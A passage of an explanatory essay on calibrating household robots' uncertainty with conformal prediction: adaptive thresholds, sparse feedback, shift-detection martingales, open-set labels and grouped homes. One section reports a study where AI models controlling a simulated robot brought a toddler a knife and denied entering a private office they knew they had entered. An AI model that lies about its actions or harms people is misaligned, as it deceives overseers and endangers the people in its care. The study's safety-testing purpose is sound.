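The figure of 18 covers errors in both directions, and most of it allows for a robot that is too cautious. An owner cares more about excess misses, which the same equation limits more tightly. The level starts at 0.15 and can't fall below −0.05, so misses can exceed 15% of the tasks by at most 0.20/0.05 = 4. That allows at most 19 misses in the first 100 tasks and 154 in the first 1,000.

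A smaller step makes the threshold steadier but weakens the bound. Gibbs and Candès use γ = 0.005 in their experiments. Here, that would allow 31 excess misses and give a two-sided bound of 171/T. They also use a simplified model to show how quickly the rule adapts. If a household is so much harder than the calibration homes that the robot has to calibrate at 5% to miss only 15% of the time, it would begin by missing about 24% of the time. With γ = 0.05, the excess miss rate halves about every 15 tasks, and the robot makes about two extra mistakes in total. With γ = 0.005, halving takes about 155 tasks, and the robot makes about twenty extra mistakes.

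Their experiments use share prices, where the true answer arrives every day. They predicted how much a share's price would move, with a 90% target, and measured coverage over two-year windows. With a fixed error level, coverage strayed far from 90% for long periods, and it failed for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive rule, coverage stayed about as close to 90% as it would if each prediction independently had a 10% chance of missing. The fixed level clearly failed on the four shares they show in detail, but the adaptive rule also did well on the other eight they examined.

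### What a correct average leaves out

The rule guarantees the correct average coverage only in the long run. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this guarantee as weaker than the usual one because coverage holds only on average over the stream of data. On the first day, the robot still uses the level set at the factory, and its prediction sets may miss the correct action in all of its first four tasks without violating the bound. When a set contains only one action and that action is wrong, the robot learns from the error only after acting on it, when the metal bowl has already been in the microwave.

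The average also doesn't protect rare dangerous tasks. If 20 of the first 1,000 tasks involve medicines or a hot stove, the robot could get all 20 wrong and stay well within its 154 permitted misses. The rule does become more cautious after each of these mistakes, but six covered tasks with cups and plates raise the level above where it was before the mistake. A developer could keep a separate working level for dangerous tasks. With only 20 of them, though, four excess misses add 20 percentage points to the miss rate, so the robot could still miss 35%.

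The proof also assumes that the full set of options includes the right answer. KnowNo's catch-all choice, "an option not listed here", formally meets this condition. Without something like it, the robot could keep every available option and still leave out the right answer, and the working level would keep falling without affecting the error rate.

### When nobody tells the robot it was wrong

The update needs err(t) after every task, but a household robot often won't get it. If the robot asks for help, the owner's reply shows whether the set contained the right option, assuming the owner answers correctly. If the set has only one option and the robot acts on it, the owner may be at work and not see the result, or may find the sponge in the wrong drawer a week later and not connect it with the robot.

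Treating silence as success would make the robot ask less and less often. Each silent task would raise the working level by 0.0075, so 47 of them, less than five days at ten tasks a day, would take the level from 0.15 to above 0.50. The threshold would then be about the median calibration score, the robot would rarely ask, and there would be even less feedback to correct it. Updating only on the tasks where the robot asked has a similar effect. The set probably contains the right answer more often on those tasks than on the ones where the model was confidently wrong, so the updates would rely on a sample that understates the error rate.

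Feedback about an action can also leave the right answer unclear. In an example from *CRAFT* (2026), which studies how robots adapt to household rules, a robot can put a glass of water next to a laptop near the table's edge or in a clear spot in the middle. If the owner objects to the first spot, the rule might be to keep drinks away from the laptop or away from the edge. When someone later moves the laptop, the robot has to decide whether the old objection still applies. In this setting, the robot gets feedback only when it completes an action, not when it holds off or fails.

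Methods exist for several kinds of partial feedback. In *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2024), the learner sees the true answer only if the prediction set contains it. One example is a search tool whose user can point to the right document only if it is among the results, much as KnowNo's user picks from a list. The method assumes independent cases from one distribution, an assumption that *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) drops. In *Efficient Online Set-valued Classification with Bandit Feedback* (Wang and Qiao, 2024), the learner gets even less information. It picks one answer and finds out only whether that answer was right, so a wrong pick rules out only that option.

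In all of these settings, a miss still produces a signal. The adaptive rule needs only that signal, because err(t) records only whether a miss occurred. The harder case in a home is when the prediction set contains a single wrong option and nobody reports the error.

### Asking at random

*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) addresses that case. In each round, the learner either gives a prediction set and gets no feedback, or requests the right answer and gives no set. It requests the answer with probability T^(−1/3), where T is the number of rounds, so over 1,000 rounds it makes about 100 requests. Each answer shows how every candidate threshold would have performed in that round. The method counts each answer about ten times to make up for the rounds without a request, and it shifts towards thresholds that produce small sets containing the right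 answer.

Random questions matter because a robot that asks only when it is unsure can miss its confident mistakes. Skalse and colleagues prove that choosing more cleverly when to ask can't improve the guarantee against a worst-case sequence. A home robot would therefore sometimes have to ask "Is this the right bowl?" even when it is sure of the answer.

The guarantee is that expected coverage is at least

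β − (2√(ln M) + 1) ÷ T^(1/3),

where β is a setting the user chooses and M is the number of candidate thresholds. With six thresholds and 1,000 tasks, the loss is 0.37, so even the strictest setting, β = 1, guarantees only 63%. This formula counts every question as a miss. An owner who counts a question as a success gets 10 points back, for a guarantee of 73%. Reducing the loss in the formula to 0.05 would take about 400,000 tasks, or 109 years at ten a day. The rate at which the loss shrinks is the best possible for this kind of feedback, so a better algorithm won't help much unless it assumes more about the home or gets more information from it. A real household does supply more, since the robot also learns from its ordinary questions.

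Results in practice were much better than the bound. Skalse and colleagues trained a small language model to sort prompts into one safe class and 13 kinds of risk, then tested it on prompts that people had reworded to evade detection. The model's accuracy fell from 79% to 59%, but coverage stayed above the guaranteed level. The method requested the answer for about 5% of prompts, and its sets were only somewhat larger than those of the adaptive rule, which used every answer. The theory assumes that the sequence is fixed before the learner starts. A robot that rearranges the kitchen breaks this assumption, because where it puts the bowls affects what it sees later.

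### Learning from a person's corrections

A robot that learns by imitating a person gets feedback whenever the person steps in. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, adapt the threshold using these occasional corrections. Their method, intermittent quantile tracking, moves the score threshold q directly:

q(t+1) = q(t) + (γ ÷ p(t)) × (err(t) − ε) if the person gives feedback, and no change otherwise.

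Here p(t) is the probability of getting feedback at that step. If the person responds one time in five, each response counts five times as much, so on average the threshold moves as if the robot had received feedback at every step. The long-run miss rate then approaches the target. This result can hold only on average over whether feedback arrives, because the threshold never moves in a run where the person happens to stay silent.

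The correction also works only if p(t) is known and doesn't depend on whether the robot was right. Owners complain about mistakes but rarely comment on successes. A robot that heard only complaints would raise its threshold without end and eventually ask about everything. The bias goes the other way for mistakes that owners tend not to notice, such as a bottle in the wrong recycling bin.

Zhao and colleagues built the method into a system called ConformalDAgger. The robot predicts its next movement, puts an interval around it, and hands control to the person when the interval gets too wide. After each round of practice, the robot retrains on the person's corrections. In simulation, an arm learned from ten demonstrations to carry a cup to a certain spot. In the sixth of 15 rounds, the simulated expert's target changed to a different spot. In that round, the share of steps on which the expert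 took over rose from about 20% to about 60% with ConformalDAgger. It stayed near 30% with EnsembleDAgger, an earlier method that asks for help when several copies of the robot's model disagree. The miss rate peaked at 0.4 and settled at about 0.2 with ConformalDAgger, while it peaked at 1.0 and ended at 0.4 with EnsembleDAgger.

They also tested a physical arm that wiped a marker line off a whiteboard. It had learned from 50 demonstrations to wipe in a straight line, and the person then switched to a zigzag. The arm asked for much more help than when the person kept to the straight line, and after retraining it wiped in a clearer zigzag than the arms trained with two of the earlier methods. The interface called on the person at random moments to keep unprompted feedback at a known 20%, so this experiment also relied on random questions.

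Both tests changed what the person wanted but not the surroundings. When the researchers instead changed the arm's starting position, which is closer to what happens in a new house, ConformalDAgger did about as well as EnsembleDAgger and only marginally better than two other methods. The long-run guarantee had little time to take effect in any of the simulations, because the system resets its thresholds at the start of each round and a round lasted at most 200 steps. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is asymptotic while robots work over finite periods.

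Calibration is harder for a robot that gathers information before it answers. The developer has to record searches that stop at some point, but the right stopping point depends on the threshold that calibration is supposed to supply. *Conformal Reasoning*, a 2024 workshop paper by Frankel, Li and colleagues, uses techniques from the adaptive rule to break this circular dependence. On medical diagnosis and on answering questions about a building while exploring it, the method reached its target coverage and explored about 20% more efficiently. Standard conformal methods covered far too much or too little on these tasks.

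### Certifying a threshold on whole tasks

A robot can also recalibrate from scratch at intervals instead of slightly adjusting the threshold after each task. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Its system, R2-VLA, keeps a memory of expert demonstrations and gives the model the four most similar ones at each step. A small added network estimates how far the model's proposed movement is from what an expert would do. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the robot asks the expert for the movement.

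The researchers choose the threshold by running whole tasks. They can't calculate the effect of a threshold from recorded data, because asking for help at one step changes what the robot sees afterwards.

1. They fix ten candidate thresholds.
2. They run the robot through 200 calibration tasks with each candidate and count the failures.
3. For each candidate, they calculate how likely it would be to see so few failures if the true failure rate were exactly the limit ε.
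4. They certify the candidate if that probability is at most 0.005, which is 0.05 divided by the ten candidates.
5. Among the certified candidates, they use the one that asked for help least.

With 95% confidence, every certified threshold then keeps the failure rate at or below ε on new tasks from the same distribution. To pass this strict test with an 80% success target, a candidate can fail at most 25 of the 200 calibration tasks, or at most two if there are only 50.

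During use, the robot stores the expert's corrections in its memory and can retrieve them later, but the model's weights stay frozen. A larger memory changes how the robot behaves, so the old threshold loses its guarantee. After each round of use, the researchers draw fresh calibration tasks and repeat the whole procedure. Under their second theorem, the failure rate stays within the limit in every round, with 95% confidence overall, if the fresh tasks are independent draws from the distribution the robot faces in that round.

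They tested three models on four groups of tasks in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which an arm moves household objects. The average results for each model were:

| Model | Success without help | Success with R2-VLA | Steps on which the robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniVLA | 51.8% | 62.8% | 20.8% |
| OpenVLA | 57.4% | 68.6% | 33.3% |
| π0-FAST | 62.8% | 72.0% | 49.0% |

The success rate reached its target in 11 of 12 settings, and in the twelfth it was 78.9% against a target of 80%. Calling the expert equally often but at random moments gave π0-FAST an average success rate of only 65.5%, so the added network does pick useful moments to call. But on the longest tasks, π0-FAST called the expert on 66% of steps and still failed more than half the time. The expert was another model, trained on data that included the demonstrations set aside for evaluation. As the memory grew over successive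 rounds, π0-FAST succeeded more often and called the expert less.

The success rates raise doubt about how well the calibration tasks matched the evaluation tasks. A threshold was certified for an 80% target only if at least 87.5% of the calibration runs succeeded with it. In the three settings with that target, π0-FAST then succeeded on 79% to 83% of the evaluation runs. Some drop is expected, because the procedure favours thresholds that happened to do well in calibration, but a gap of four to nine points suggests that the evaluation runs were also somewhat harder.

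The experiments didn't test a shift that the calibration missed, because in every round the fresh calibration tasks came from the same benchmark as the test tasks. In a new house, the theorem would require calibration tasks from that house. Running ten candidates on 200 tasks each would take 2,000 complete runs, with someone judging every outcome. At ten runs a day that is 200 days, and the robot would need another 2,000 runs each time its memory grew. This delay doesn't show up in the paper because a simulator can reset a kitchen instantly. A developer might need far fewer cases from the new home if they combined them with data from other homes, but that requires assumptions about how the homes are related.

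### Alarms for a calibration that no longer applies

A robot that can't recalibrate might still notice that it needs to. It could use a conformal test martingale, which is a running bet against exchangeability. The robot gives each new case a p-value based on how its score ranks among all the scores so far. If the cases are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets on each p-value at fair odds, so the capital tends to grow only if exchangeability has failed. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) explains that the capital shrinks when nothing has changed. If the robot raises an alarm when the capital reaches 100, the chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 1%, however long it runs.

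The gambler has to bet on the p-values alone because, according to *Betting on Moments* (2026), a martingale that uses the full data would stay constant and so could never raise an alarm.

Suppose the bet multiplies the capital by 1.5 when a new score is in the upper half of the scores so far, and by 0.5 when it is in the lower half. In a new home where 80% of scores fall in the upper half, the capital would reach 100 after about 25 tasks. Even if every score fell in the upper half, it would take 12 tasks.

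The delay is much longer if the change comes late. Over 100 uneventful tasks, this bet shrinks the capital to less than a millionth, and the capital would then take about 100 tasks after a change to reach the alarm level. After 1,000 uneventful tasks, it would take about 800. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) proves that standard conformal martingales can have delays that grow in proportion to the time before the change. The paper's remedy is to start a new bet at every task and combine them all, so that recent evidence doesn't have to make up for old losses. If the change comes after T tasks, the delay is then about ln T divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easy the new cases are to tell from the old ones. No method can do better when T is large. For a change after 1,000 tasks, a divergence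 of 0.72 gives a delay of about 10 tasks, while a subtle change with a divergence of 0.05 gives about 140.

All these alarms use the scores of true answers, which the robot often won't have. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by comparing images. A small neural network takes one old image and one new one in random order and predicts which is newer. If nothing has changed, it is right half the time. Each correct prediction multiplies the capital by 1.46 and each wrong one by 0.54, so even if every prediction is correct, reaching 100 takes 13 episodes. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (Hindy, Luo and colleagues, 2024) runs one such monitor on the robot's inputs and another on its outputs, to tell a failing camera from a new environment. The table gives the average number of episodes before an alarm.

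| Study | Change | Learned monitor | Standard conformal martingale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | daylight fades on a simulated runway | 14.5 | 161.2, and no alarm in 34 of 100 trials |
| Luo and colleagues | camera knocked askew | 21.8 | not reported |
| Hindy and colleagues | camera images become noisy | 14.9 | 38.1 |
| Hindy and colleagues | aircraft moves to a new airport | 21.7 | 62.8 |

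The monitor built by Luo and colleagues raised two false alarms in 300 trials with no change, which is within its 1% limit. They also tested it on a physical robot docking with a target, which they gradually covered with white strips. The alarm came at episode 21, and the robot first failed at episode 30.

The new airport is the test most like a new home, and it shows why an image-based alarm would be little use on arrival. A classifier can easily tell one kitchen from a collection of others, so the alarm would go off after 15 or 20 tasks in almost every house, including those where the threshold works well. It would be more useful later, once the robot has a record of that kitchen and could detect a renovation or a smeared lens.

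Luo and colleagues state that their monitor isn't meant to respond to a single rare event, because one odd case can't show whether the distribution has changed. The insulin pen on the desk is such an event. If a household leaves one out once a year, the alarm won't have sounded and the working level won't have changed by the time the robot puts the pen in the drawer.

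## The view that no coverage guarantee reaches unforeseen objects

Recalibrating in the home changes the robot's threshold but doesn't give it new object names or actions. If the robot has no name for an object, or no suitable action on its list, a looser threshold only adds more wrong options. Some people therefore think that no coverage guarantee extends to unforeseen objects. They accept that average coverage can hold across many homes, but they deny that we can infer anything from the average about an object nobody planned for.

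Suppose an owner leaves a steel lunch jar of soup on the counter, next to a ceramic mug and a sponge, and asks the robot to heat the leftovers. The robot should pour the soup into the mug and microwave the mug. No calibration scene contained a steel lunch jar, and the robot's detector has no label for one, so it misidentifies the jar as a plastic bowl.

### One description for two objects

KnowNo's language model then receives a description listing a plastic bowl, a mug and a sponge. Suppose it assigns a confidence of 0.90 to putting the bowl in the microwave and 0.02 to the correct answer, "an option not listed here". With the cutoff of 0.21 from the two-bowl example, only the first option stays in the prediction set, so the robot microwaves the steel jar without asking.

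No cutoff can fix this without making the robot ask far more questions. The model receives the same text when the object really is a plastic bowl, so its confidences are the same. To keep "not listed" in the set for the jar, the cutoff would have to fall to 0.02, and the robot would then ask about every plastic bowl. If one reported bowl in 200 is really something else, the owner would answer 199 needless questions for each useful one.

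Adding steel jars to the calibration set may not stop the robot from microwaving them. Suppose 2 of the 400 calibration scenes contain a jar that the detector calls a plastic bowl, and both get a score of 0.98, among the highest in the set. KnowNo's threshold for an 85% target leaves about 43 of the 400 scores above it, and the two jars can easily be among those. The guarantee then holds for new scenes from the same source, but the robot still microwaves every steel jar. This is consistent with KnowNo's theorem, which assumes that the text fully describes the objects.

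A longer list of labels solves only part of the problem. Suppose the developer adds the label "steel lunch jar" to the detector but still has no calibration pictures of one. The right name can now appear in a prediction set, but the threshold is based only on the scores of familiar objects, and the jar's scores could all lie above it. If the calibration process could never have produced a steel lunch jar, only an infinite threshold is certain to cover it.

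Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, calculate the loss of coverage when a standard method can choose only among labels it has already seen. If p is the probability that the next object is of a new kind, then

1 − ε − p ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − p.

The upper limit holds because the prediction set never contains the name of a new kind of object, so coverage on new kinds is zero. With an 85% target and a 20% chance that an object is of a new kind (p = 0.20), coverage is at most 80%, even if the set includes every label the robot knows. In the paper's example, the method has 100 labelled cases and the next label has an even chance of being new, so coverage is at most 50% despite the nominal 90% guarantee.

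Xie and colleagues prove this for exchangeable data, so the loss occurs even without distribution shift. Even if a developer sampled customers' homes perfectly, the robot could still encounter new kinds of object, because no finite sample contains everything people keep in their kitchens.

### How the jar can reach the planner

A missing label is only one way an unforeseen object can cause trouble. The detector might miss the jar entirely, or it might label the jar correctly while the language model fails to list a suitable action. The table uses invented confidences to show what KnowNo would do in each case.

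| What the detector does | Favoured action | Confidence in it | Confidence in "not listed" | Result with a cutoff of 0.21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the jar | mug in microwave | 0.70 | 0.14 | heats an empty mug |
| Calls it a plastic bowl | bowl in microwave | 0.90 | 0.02 | microwaves the steel jar |
| Names it correctly, model unsure | jar in microwave | 0.40 | 0.35 | asks |
| Names it correctly, model overconfident | jar in microwave | 0.80 | 0.08 | microwaves the steel jar |

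When the detector misses the jar, the model chooses among actions for a counter described as holding only a mug and a sponge. With a good model, "not listed" might still reach the cutoff, because the owner mentioned leftovers and the description contains no food. But that clue depends on the wording of the request. If the owner had asked the robot to wipe the counter, nothing in the text would suggest a jar was in the way, and the robot could knock it over.

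When the detector calls the jar a plastic bowl, the fifth option doesn't help, because the favoured action, microwaving the leftovers in the bowl, is sensible for the scene described. A better language model would probably be more confident in that action, so improving the planner without improving the detector could make the mistake more likely.

"An option not listed here" can work as intended when the detector names the jar correctly but the list lacks the right action. For example, the four proposed actions might all involve moving an object, while the right one involves pouring. The robot then asks, as it did about the unlisted glass bowl, if the model gives the fifth option a probability of at least 0.21. Ivanova and colleagues found that language models tended to put nearly all their probability on one option in their kitchen tasks. If the model does so here, the robot will microwave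 the jar even though the jar was identified correctly.

Calibrating the detector as well as the planner could catch more of these errors. Ren and colleagues name this as future work, along with calibrating the robot's physical skills. The detector would then pass on a set of labels instead of one. Suppose the jar's set contained both "plastic bowl" and "metal bowl". Both labels would be wrong, but the second would give the planner a reason to ask whether the object is metal, which could prevent a fire.

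This objection is fair against the strictest version of the view, because a new kind of object can still share the property that matters with something familiar. For many household objects, a good detector would probably include a close enough label in its prediction set, but calibration on familiar objects doesn't guarantee this. For example, a steel jar with a matte white coating might produce a set containing only plastic bowls and tubs.

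### A label for kinds nobody has seen

The paper by Xie and colleagues that measures the loss also contains the best reply to this view. It adds one more label, called the joker, to stand for every kind of object that does not appear in the labelled data. A joker in the prediction set for the jar signals that the object may be something the robot has no name for, so the robot can ask what it is before a wrong name reaches the planner.

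KnowNo's fifth option has a similar purpose, but the language model sets that option's confidence score, whereas a statistical test with a known error rate determines whether the joker stays in the set. The test builds on a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, drawing on an idea of Alan Turing's. The method estimates the probability that the next specimen in a survey belongs to a species that nobody has recorded yet.

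The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next object is of a new kind is the share of objects seen so far whose kind appears only once. If a developer has labelled 400 objects from kitchen counters, and 24 of them, such as a garlic press and an egg slicer, are the only ones of their kind in the data, the estimate is 24/400, or 6%.

This works because the objects are exchangeable, so each of the 401 objects (the 400 old ones and the next one) is equally likely to have come last. The last object is new if no other object is of its kind. The chance that the next object is new is therefore the expected share of the 401 objects that are the only one of their kind. The developer has seen only 400, but one more object changes that share very little.

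To turn the estimate into a test, Xie and colleagues start from the hypothesis that the next object is of a new kind. Its p-value is

(M + 1) ÷ (n + 1),

where M is the number of kinds seen exactly once and n is the number of labelled objects. Here that is 25/401, or 6.2%. The joker drops out of the set only if the p-value is at or below a chosen limit. The researchers prove that the probability of an object being new and also having a p-value at or below the limit is no greater than the limit itself. They also prove that no valid test based only on how often each kind occurs can give a smaller p-value, unless it adds random noise.

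This version is not much use to a robot, because every object gets the same p-value. With a limit of 2%, the joker would stay in every set, and the robot would ask about every mug. The researchers therefore add information about what the object looks like. They train a model on the kinds seen at least twice, and it gives each object a score for how much it resembles them. The new p-value counts only those one-off objects that look at least as familiar as the object in question:

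(1 + number of one-off objects at least as familiar) ÷ (n + 1).

| Object on the counter | One-off objects at least as familiar, out of 24 | p-value | Joker, with a limit of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary mug | 0 | 0.2% | drops out |
| The steel jar, in good light | 17 | 4.5% | stays in |
| The steel jar, in dim light, looking like a bowl | 3 | 1.0% | drops out |

In good light, the jar looks stranger than most of the one-off objects did, so the robot asks about it. In dim light, the jar looks like a bowl, so the joker drops out of the prediction set and the robot repeats its original mistake. The method limits how often this mistake happens but does not rule it out.

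A second test works in the other direction. It starts from the hypothesis that the object's kind is already in the data, and if the evidence against that is strong enough, the set contains only the joker. The developer divides the total allowed error between the three ways in which the final set can be wrong. With an 85% target, the division might be:

| Error | Share of all objects allowed |
|---|---|
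| The kind is known, but the ordinary prediction set leaves out its name | 11% |
| The kind is new, but the set leaves out the joker | 2% |
| The kind is known, but the set contains only the joker | 2% |

The set can't be wrong in any other way, so the errors add up to at most 15% and coverage is at least 85%, if the joker counts as correct when the kind of object is new. This holds even if there are infinitely many kinds of object. However, the robot has to calibrate its ordinary labels at 89% instead of 85%, which makes their sets larger.

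The 2% for new kinds is a share of all objects, so if 6% of objects are of new kinds, up to a third of those can have prediction sets that omit the joker without breaking the guarantee. An owner with a steel jar therefore can't take the 85% as the chance that the robot will recognise the jar as unfamiliar.

### Tests on simulated data and on faces

Xie and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data with 2,000 labelled cases and a 90% target. They varied how often new labels appeared, from never to one case in three. The standard method's coverage fell as new labels became more common, and it could be no higher than two thirds when they made up a third of cases. The method with the joker stayed at or above 90% throughout. It also covered labels that were new or had appeared only once, which the standard method covered poorly.

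The next experiment used photographs of 2,000 celebrities, with a new person standing in for a new kind of object. The target coverage was 80%, and the number of labelled photographs ranged from 2,000 to 6,000. When there were few labelled photographs, many of the people in the test photographs did not appear in them, and the standard method missed the target. The method with the joker met the target at every sample size.

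The tests support the theorem, and the face experiment uses real images. However, the researchers cropped and aligned every face before classification, while a robot must first find the jar on a crowded counter. The joker does not help with an object the detector misses, because there is no image region to test.

In the experiments, the researchers used cross-validation to choose how to divide the allowed error, trying several divisions on held-out parts of the data. The proof requires the division to be fixed in advance, so the guarantee does not apply to the reported coverage, though that coverage is evidence that tuning does little harm in practice.

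The researchers also put every one-off case into the training data instead of the calibration data. A classifier can't learn to recognise someone from a picture it never trains on, while one extra calibration case contributes little to setting the threshold. This split breaks exchangeability between calibration and test cases, but they corrected for it with weights they could calculate exactly because they had designed the split. The resulting prediction sets were much smaller than those from a random split. A developer with only one picture of a steel jar should probably use it for training too.

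### A house with more new kinds than usual

The open-set guarantee assumes that all data are exchangeable, including objects of new kinds. In the kitchen example, it therefore covers homes where new kinds turn up about 6% of the time and look about as unusual as the one-off objects did in calibration. Xie and colleagues leave shifted data to future work.

Suppose the owner collects camping gear and imported kitchen tools, so that 20% of the objects on the counter are of new kinds. If the prediction set still omits the joker for a third of these, and the robot does no worse on familiar objects than before, overall coverage falls only slightly, to about 82%, even with more than three times as many new objects. The standard method could reach at most 80%, and only by covering every familiar object.

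The loss is much greater if the new objects resemble familiar ones. If every piece of camping gear looked like an ordinary bowl or cup, the joker would be left out of the prediction set every time, and coverage could fall to about 69%. The 6% estimate would not reflect this drop, because it comes from the labelled objects and does not change when the robot enters a different house.

The robot could update the estimate from objects in the home, but it would need the true names of quite a few of them. With 20 labelled objects, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 4.8%, so the joker could never drop out at a limit of 2%. The robot would need at least 49 labelled objects before it could stop asking about even an ordinary mug.

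Learning in the home helps once the owner has named the steel lunch jar, because the robot can then add the label and the jar is no longer a new kind of object. Xie and colleagues mention growing the label list this way as an extension, ideally without retraining the classifier each time. Unlike the adaptive methods, which react only after a mistake, the open-set method gives the robot a reason to ask the first time.

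### Testing for unusual inputs

A developer can also try to detect strange objects without assuming how often they occur. The usual method scores how unusual each picture looks and turns the score into a p-value, using the same formula that decides whether an option stays in a prediction set. If the picture comes from the same source as the calibration pictures, which is the hypothesis being tested, the p-value has at most a 5% chance of being 5% or lower. A robot that raises an alarm whenever the p-value is 5% or lower therefore raises false alarms for at most 5% of familiar objects.

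The guarantee doesn't cover how often the alarm detects an unfamiliar object. If 39 of 399 calibration pictures look at least as unusual as the steel jar, the jar's p-value is 40/400, or 10%, and the alarm doesn't sound. A pineapple that looks stranger than every calibration picture has a p-value of 1/400 and sets off the alarm. A device that sounded at random 5% of the time, whatever the camera showed, would meet the same guarantee and miss 95% of steel jars.

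With better features, the alarm can detect far more than that, and a developer can measure the improvement on objects left out of training. But the measured rate applies only to those objects. To bound the rate for unforeseen objects, the developer would need a representative sample of them, which nobody has.

The Good–Turing test starts from the hypothesis that the object is new, so it limits the opposite error, in which a new object passes as a known one. To do this, it treats the kinds that appear only once in the data as a sample of what new kinds look like. The ordinary alarm doesn't make this assumption and doesn't limit how often new objects are missed. Neither test bounds the chance of missing the steel jar if it is unlike anything the calibration process could have produced.

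False alarms also limit how sensitive the robot can be. If it looks at 50 familiar objects a day, a 5% limit on false alarms allows two or three a day on average. A 1% limit allows one every two days, but makes the robot more likely to miss the jar. In a new kitchen, even an ordinary mug may look strange, so the robot could ask about far more than 5% of familiar objects.

Some engineers monitor the robot's behaviour instead of its surroundings. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) develops monitors that detect inconsistent movements and a lack of progress on the task, without needing examples of failure. Such a monitor could detect a gripper that keeps slipping on the smooth steel. It would have less evidence of a problem if the robot picked up the jar, put it in the microwave and closed the door without difficulty, because the movements would be steady and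 the task would appear to be going well.

### When the model has to see the scene for itself

One obvious objection is that the detector in the jar example is out of date. A current vision-language model processes the image directly and has no fixed list of labels, so it might recognise a steel jar and rule out putting it in the microwave. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) reports that such models have planned a rover's route on Mars and outperformed purpose-built robot models at handling objects.

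Their own experiments suggest that a model that can identify the right action from a written description may still fail to take it when it has to perceive the situation first. They tested the five latest generally available Claude models, from the AI company Anthropic, in six everyday scenarios. In one version, the model read about the situation and described what it would do. In the other, it controlled a simulated robot in the same situation.

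In the text version, the models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless. When they controlled the robot, they often failed to understand their surroundings and behaved much less safely. Claude Haiku 5.5, one of the smaller models, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had gone in.

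The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures, and they caution that the rates do not reflect how often such failures would happen in real use. With 100 runs, the figure of 30 is accurate to within about ten points for that model in that scenario, but it is not an estimate of the risk in an ordinary household. The comparison between text and robot is more informative because both used the same models and situations.

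A developer who calibrated one of these models on 400 accurate written descriptions of scenes would probably get low scores and a tight threshold, since the model nearly always chooses well from text. That threshold would be too tight for a robot that has to work out from its camera what is on the counter. The steel jar is an extreme case, because the description would read "steel jar", but the robot would mistake the jar for a bowl.

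The office result points to a different problem, because the model knew or suspected what it had done and still denied it. Methods that recalibrate in the home require feedback on when the robot was wrong, and an owner who finds a scorched microwave might ask the robot what happened. If the robot's answer can be false, the owner needs another source, such as a camera recording.

The experiments are weaker evidence about unforeseen objects. Knives, toddlers and offices are familiar to these models, so the failures show that perception can go wrong even with ordinary things. They also don't count against conformal prediction itself. A developer could calibrate with the model controlling the simulated robot, and count every knife it brings to a toddler as an error when setting the threshold. The calibration cases would then be much more like real use, but only for the objects in the simulator,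 which would include a steel lunch jar only if someone had thought to add one.

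## Whether homes can be treated as exchangeable, and how many are needed

On the population view, the guarantee covers even homes with a steel lunch jar, provided the customer's home is exchangeable with the calibration homes. The other views differ from it on that condition. The guarantee also depends on the number of homes, and homes are much harder to collect than tasks.

### Why ten homes do not give 400 cases

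Suppose a developer records 40 tasks in each of ten homes and then sells the robot to an eleventh household. The rank argument works only if the new task is equally likely to hold any position among the 401. But the new task is the only one from its home, while each old task shares its worktop, lighting and owner's habits with 39 others, so anyone could pick the new task out of a shuffled list. Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, make the same point about medical databases, where an observation on a new patient is no longer exchangeable with the data once any patient has contributed more than one observation.

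How much this matters depends on how alike the tasks in one home are. Survey statisticians have a standard formula for the effective number of cases:

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of tasks, m is the number per home, and ρ is the correlation between two tasks in the same home, here in whether the prediction set misses the right answer. With ten homes and a correlation of 0.05, the 400 tasks are worth about 136 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2 they are worth about 45, and if every task in a home succeeds or fails together, they are worth ten. One task from each of 400 homes would count in full.

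A small sample of homes can miss a whole type of home. Suppose one home in five is hard for the robot, so that every score there is higher than any score elsewhere. About 11% of samples of ten homes contain no hard home, and a developer who calibrates for 85% coverage on such a sample will get 68% across customers' homes. Another 27% of samples contain exactly one hard home, which gives about 76%. By contrast, with 400 independent tasks, only one calibration set in a hundred would leave coverage below about 81%.

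### Giving each home an equal say

*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) replaces ordinary exchangeability with hierarchical exchangeability, a condition suited to grouped data. It requires that swapping whole homes, or swapping tasks within a home, leaves the joint probability of the data unchanged. Tasks in the same home can still resemble each other to any degree.

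Closed-loop shift can still make the tasks within a home non-exchangeable, because their order then matters. A developer can avoid this by giving each home a single score for a whole sequence of tasks.

Dunn and colleagues' simplest method picks one task at random from each home, discards the rest and calibrates as usual. The remaining tasks are exchangeable with one from a new home, so the usual guarantee holds, and an 85% target needs only six homes for a finite threshold. But the result depends heavily on which tasks the developer draws. In a simulation with 100 groups of 100 observations, Dunn and colleagues repeated the draw 1,000 times on the same data, and the lower end of a 90% prediction interval ranged from −3.6 to −1.7. They therefore recommend either repeating the draw many times and averaging the p-values, or using CDF pooling, which averages the groups' score distributions and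 takes the threshold from the average.

Lee and colleagues' method, hierarchical conformal prediction, keeps every task but gives each home the same total weight. With K calibration homes, of which home k has N(k) tasks, the weights are

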